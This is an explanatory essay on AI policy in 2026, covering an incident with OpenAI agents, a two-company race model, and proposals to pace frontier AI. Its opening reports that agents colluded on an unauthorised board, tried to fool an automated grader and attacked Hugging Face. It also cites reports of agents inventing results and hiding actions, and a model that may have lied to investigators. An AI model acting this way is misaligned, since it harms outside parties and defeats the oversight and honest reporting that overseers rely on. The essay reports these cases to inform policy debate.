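OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two of them from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had been giving the agents cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible. About 1,200 agents worked together to cheat, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). They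 coordinated on an unauthorised message board, looked for ways to fool the automated grader, and attacked Hugging Face as part of that search. Some gave up their own chance of success to help the group.

This was an accident rather than misuse, because nobody told the agents to attack anyone. No rival had provoked OpenAI, and the harm was not a side effect of wealth. Competition may have contributed if it made OpenAI rush its testing, as it contributed to the switched-off brake in the Uber car.

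Smaller accidents of this kind had happened before. In May, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by inventing results or hiding what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The break-in hurt nobody and cost little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be less than 1 per cent of a year's world output, far below Bostrom's threshold of devastation, but Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing as models become more capable. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with incidents six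 months earlier. This is an expert's impression, as nobody has a scale for measuring how close an incident comes to takeover.

### A race between two companies

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how sensible companies could end up taking enormous risks. Each company has a level of skill, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. More safety means slower progress, so the company with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A company scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* measures enmity, or how much a company minds losing.

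Suppose company A leads company B by 0.2, both know it, and *e* is 0.5. If A chose perfect safety, B could overtake it by choosing a safety level just under 0.8. B's expected payoff would then be nearly 0.8, compared with 0.5 if it let A win. So A has to give up some safety to stay ahead.

How much it gives up depends on when B stops wanting to overtake. If A chooses *s*, B can win only with a safety level just below *s* − 0.2, and that is also roughly what B would expect to gain. By staying behind, B expects 0.5*s*. The two are equal when

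*s* − 0.2 = 0.5*s*

which gives *s* = 0.4. A wins, but with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. A's expected result is 0.4 and B's is 0.2. If B could make a binding promise not to overtake, A could be perfectly safe, and they would get 1 and 0.5. Both companies would gain from an agreement, provided A could check that B was keeping it.

In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Amodei wants the US to restrict sales of advanced chips to China so that democracies keep a lead and have time to be careful. In the model, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 would raise safety from 0.4 to 0.8 if *e* stayed at 0.5. But if the restrictions also made the rivalry twice as bitter, raising *e* to 1, safety would stay at 0.4.

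More rivals make the race more dangerous, and knowing more about them can too. The next table gives the average chance of disaster, assuming that *e* is 1 and that each company's skill is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

| Companies | Nobody knows any company's skill, even their own | Everybody knows every company's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

A company that can see a rival just behind it knows that cutting corners would change the result, while one that knows nothing about its position can't tell whether it would.

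The model has a single finish line and a single prize, so these percentages are not forecasts. Real companies release one AI system after another, and may lose customers if a system does harm. Amodei also describes a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices to attract staff. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. In the model, this would be a reward for choosing a higher *s*. It could encourage practices that are visible to recruits and easy to adopt, but would probably do less to persuade a company to give up a lead.

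### June to September

The first of the year's main proposals was an executive order that President Trump signed in June. It called for companies to voluntarily give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department went further than the order, using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not allow them back until 1 July. In October Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system.

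In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from the same month, Amodei asked for binding rules modelled on those for aircraft. Outside testers would examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

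On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signers. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the signers asked the American government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would be needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. They did not ask for the slowdown itself. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

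Amodei called for the slowdown itself on 12 September. He gave two reasons: the break-in, and a sharp acceleration since about the summer as AI took on more of the work of building AI. He had seen little point in the pause that other people proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful ones. Now, he thought, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three parts:

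- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside each company with access like an employee's, and report whether it was keeping its safety commitments.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- **Coordination with everyone else.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China, as far as they could check compliance.

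Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed that AI should slow down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Two days later, Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Antitrust law is meant to stop companies from agreeing to sell a worse product or improve it more slowly, and a safety pact could look just like such an agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman thought that safety work did not need to wait for one.

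On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Each company promised four layers of oversight: controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of its board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

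### Speed limits and capability limits

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned his plan into an outline for legislation. The legislation would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and accept embedded evaluators. It would also set safety standards that companies must meet before going further. The most novel part is a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a better one.

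A wait of two or three months between generations of models could matter a great deal if AI speeds up its own development. If the next generation took 120 days to build and each later one took half as long as the one before, ten generations would take about 240 days. A hundred would take about the same, because the later ones would take almost no time. With a 60-day wait between generations, ten would take about 780 days and a hundred more than 16 years. Nobody knows whether progress will speed up like this, and the wait would help only if people used it to test the new model and had the power to stop the next one.

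A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different proposal. They want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise the limits as safety methods improve. To pass each limit, a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing. According to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026), they argue that even a system designed to do what people want could escape human control if it were far beyond people's understanding.

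Their main yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *pₙ*, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Models actually predict fragments of words, but the measure works the same way. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested this measure on 22 November. Its advantage is that a company can calculate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

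Pachocki admits that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own private code, so nobody outside the company can check them.

On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's scores and offering to cooperate. Kaplan argued, however, that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also thought a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful work. A company could stop just short of the limit on predicting text and then add abilities this way. Kaplan works for OpenAI's main competitor, but Pachocki had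 already conceded part of the objection.

The race model suggests that publishing scores would also raise the risk if nothing binds the companies, because each would learn how close its rivals were. Scores should therefore come with an enforceable limit, and preferably should not be published long before it takes effect.

### Talks with China

In his essays, Amodei treats China as both a possible partner and the main reason not to stop. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he raised the idea of an agreed worldwide pause but thought it unlikely. In September, during a state visit by Xi Jinping, the White House announced a dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US treasury secretary said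 the two leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

The hotline could be useful if an AI system in one country attacked computers in the other, because the first country's government could say that it had not ordered the attack. The other side would have to decide whether to believe it, as with the nuclear hotline. A hotline does not limit what either country builds. Satellites could not check a limit on AI the way they once counted missile silos, because their images show a data centre but not what its computers are doing.

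### Who would be bound

The proposals differ greatly in whom they bind and how anyone would check compliance.

| Proposal | Who would be bound | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's June order | Nobody; companies volunteer | The government sees models before release |
| Employees' letter | Nobody | Signers want the tools for this developed |
| Amodei's September plan | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promises to admit evaluators | Evaluators inside each company |
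| White House accord | Six companies, without legal force | Outside auditors, with no common testing method |
| Amodei's November outline | All American frontier companies, if it became law | Audits, embedded evaluators and a government power to block models |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Companies that agreed | Perplexity and other tests; no verifier named |
| American–Chinese talks | Two governments, with no published limits | A hotline for incidents |

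State laws are narrower but have legal force. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety plans and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of their annual revenue. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. These laws should make dangers easier to see, but none of them limits how fast companies may develop AI.

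### Whose interests a slowdown serves

Some conservatives think Amodei's real aim is to protect his company. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would drive out small competitors that can't afford to comply. It also questions the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but one of its funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

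The charge is more convincing for some rules than for others. A $10 million audit could ruin a start-up but would only inconvenience a large company, though lawmakers can exempt small companies, as New York has done. A cap on capability would hurt the leaders most, because everyone else could catch up while they waited, but it would also stop a newcomer from overtaking them with a better method. The objection about evaluators is harder to answer. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors work for the government, whereas Accenture will be paid by the company it evaluates.

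People would also die because of a delay if AI could have saved them. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, is well aware of this. About 60 million people die each year. If AI will eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, postponing this by one year would lead to about 6 million more deaths. A disaster at Bostrom's threshold would kill 1.2 billion people, so, counting only lives, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such a disaster by more than half a percentage point. Companies could still sell existing models, so less would be lost by waiting. But nobody has shown how much a year of safety research reduces the risk, and the delay would lead to just as many deaths if the year were used carelessly.

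Other critics want much stricter rules than Amodei does. Representative Ro Khanna would ban AI that improves itself and make developers criminally liable for harm, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. WLRN reports that their definition of superintelligence includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance". Such a ban would be hard to apply, because models exceed people at some kinds of thinking long before they do at others. A ban in one country would also leave its rivals free to continue.

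Safety plans also tend to leave out work and inequality. Economic disruption is one of Amodei's five risks, and more than 200 economists and AI figures called for action on it in July, as Guggenheim (2026) reports in *AI & Tech Brief*. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who is sceptical about how much AI raises productivity, told Guggenheim that AI would probably displace 10 per cent of jobs within a decade. In June Amodei proposed wage insurance, tax incentives for keeping staff and publicly funded investment accounts, but none of the five principles in his November outline concerns jobs or the distribution of wealth. A perfectly safe model could still take away workers' bargaining power, and its owners would have little reason to slow down because of that. But slower development would give parliaments more time to tax the owners, and a narrow safety bill may be easier to pass than one that also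 decides how the wealth is distributed.

### Progress by December

People know much more about the danger than they did a year earlier, mostly because OpenAI disclosed an embarrassing accident and let outsiders study it, though on its own terms. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI's agents had been hacking undetected for two months, but the investigation covered only the week of the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on a type of AI model that had been involved in the attack. METR's chief scientist called the model's analysis "very credulous" because the agents' reasoning often swayed it, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them. Thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* welcomes embedded evaluators but finds that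 companies have not given them all the promised access, partly to protect trade secrets.

Agreement has gone further than seemed likely in the spring. Four rival leaders support a slower pace, and two companies have acted on it at some disadvantage to themselves. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic separately delayed work on its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI complains that it makes such choices without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, which is the problem company A faces in the race model. The companies still have not agreed on a common measure, a first limit or a date.

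Enforcement has hardly begun. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor appointed by the government. The export controls used in June show that the US government can stop a release within days, but they are a poor substitute for a law because companies cannot know in advance what standard they must meet. The bipartisan Frontier Act, introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", but Congress has not passed it.

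The chances of slowing frontier AI improved in November, when Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. The podcaster Rob Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that they will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. If all of them supported a bill, they would need only four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto by Trump, who opposes binding rules, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks an override would be hard at present levels of concern, although four in five Americans want to keep safety rules for AI even if the rules slow its development. He expects more support for narrower measures, such as requiring companies to report incidents to Congress and protect their models from theft.
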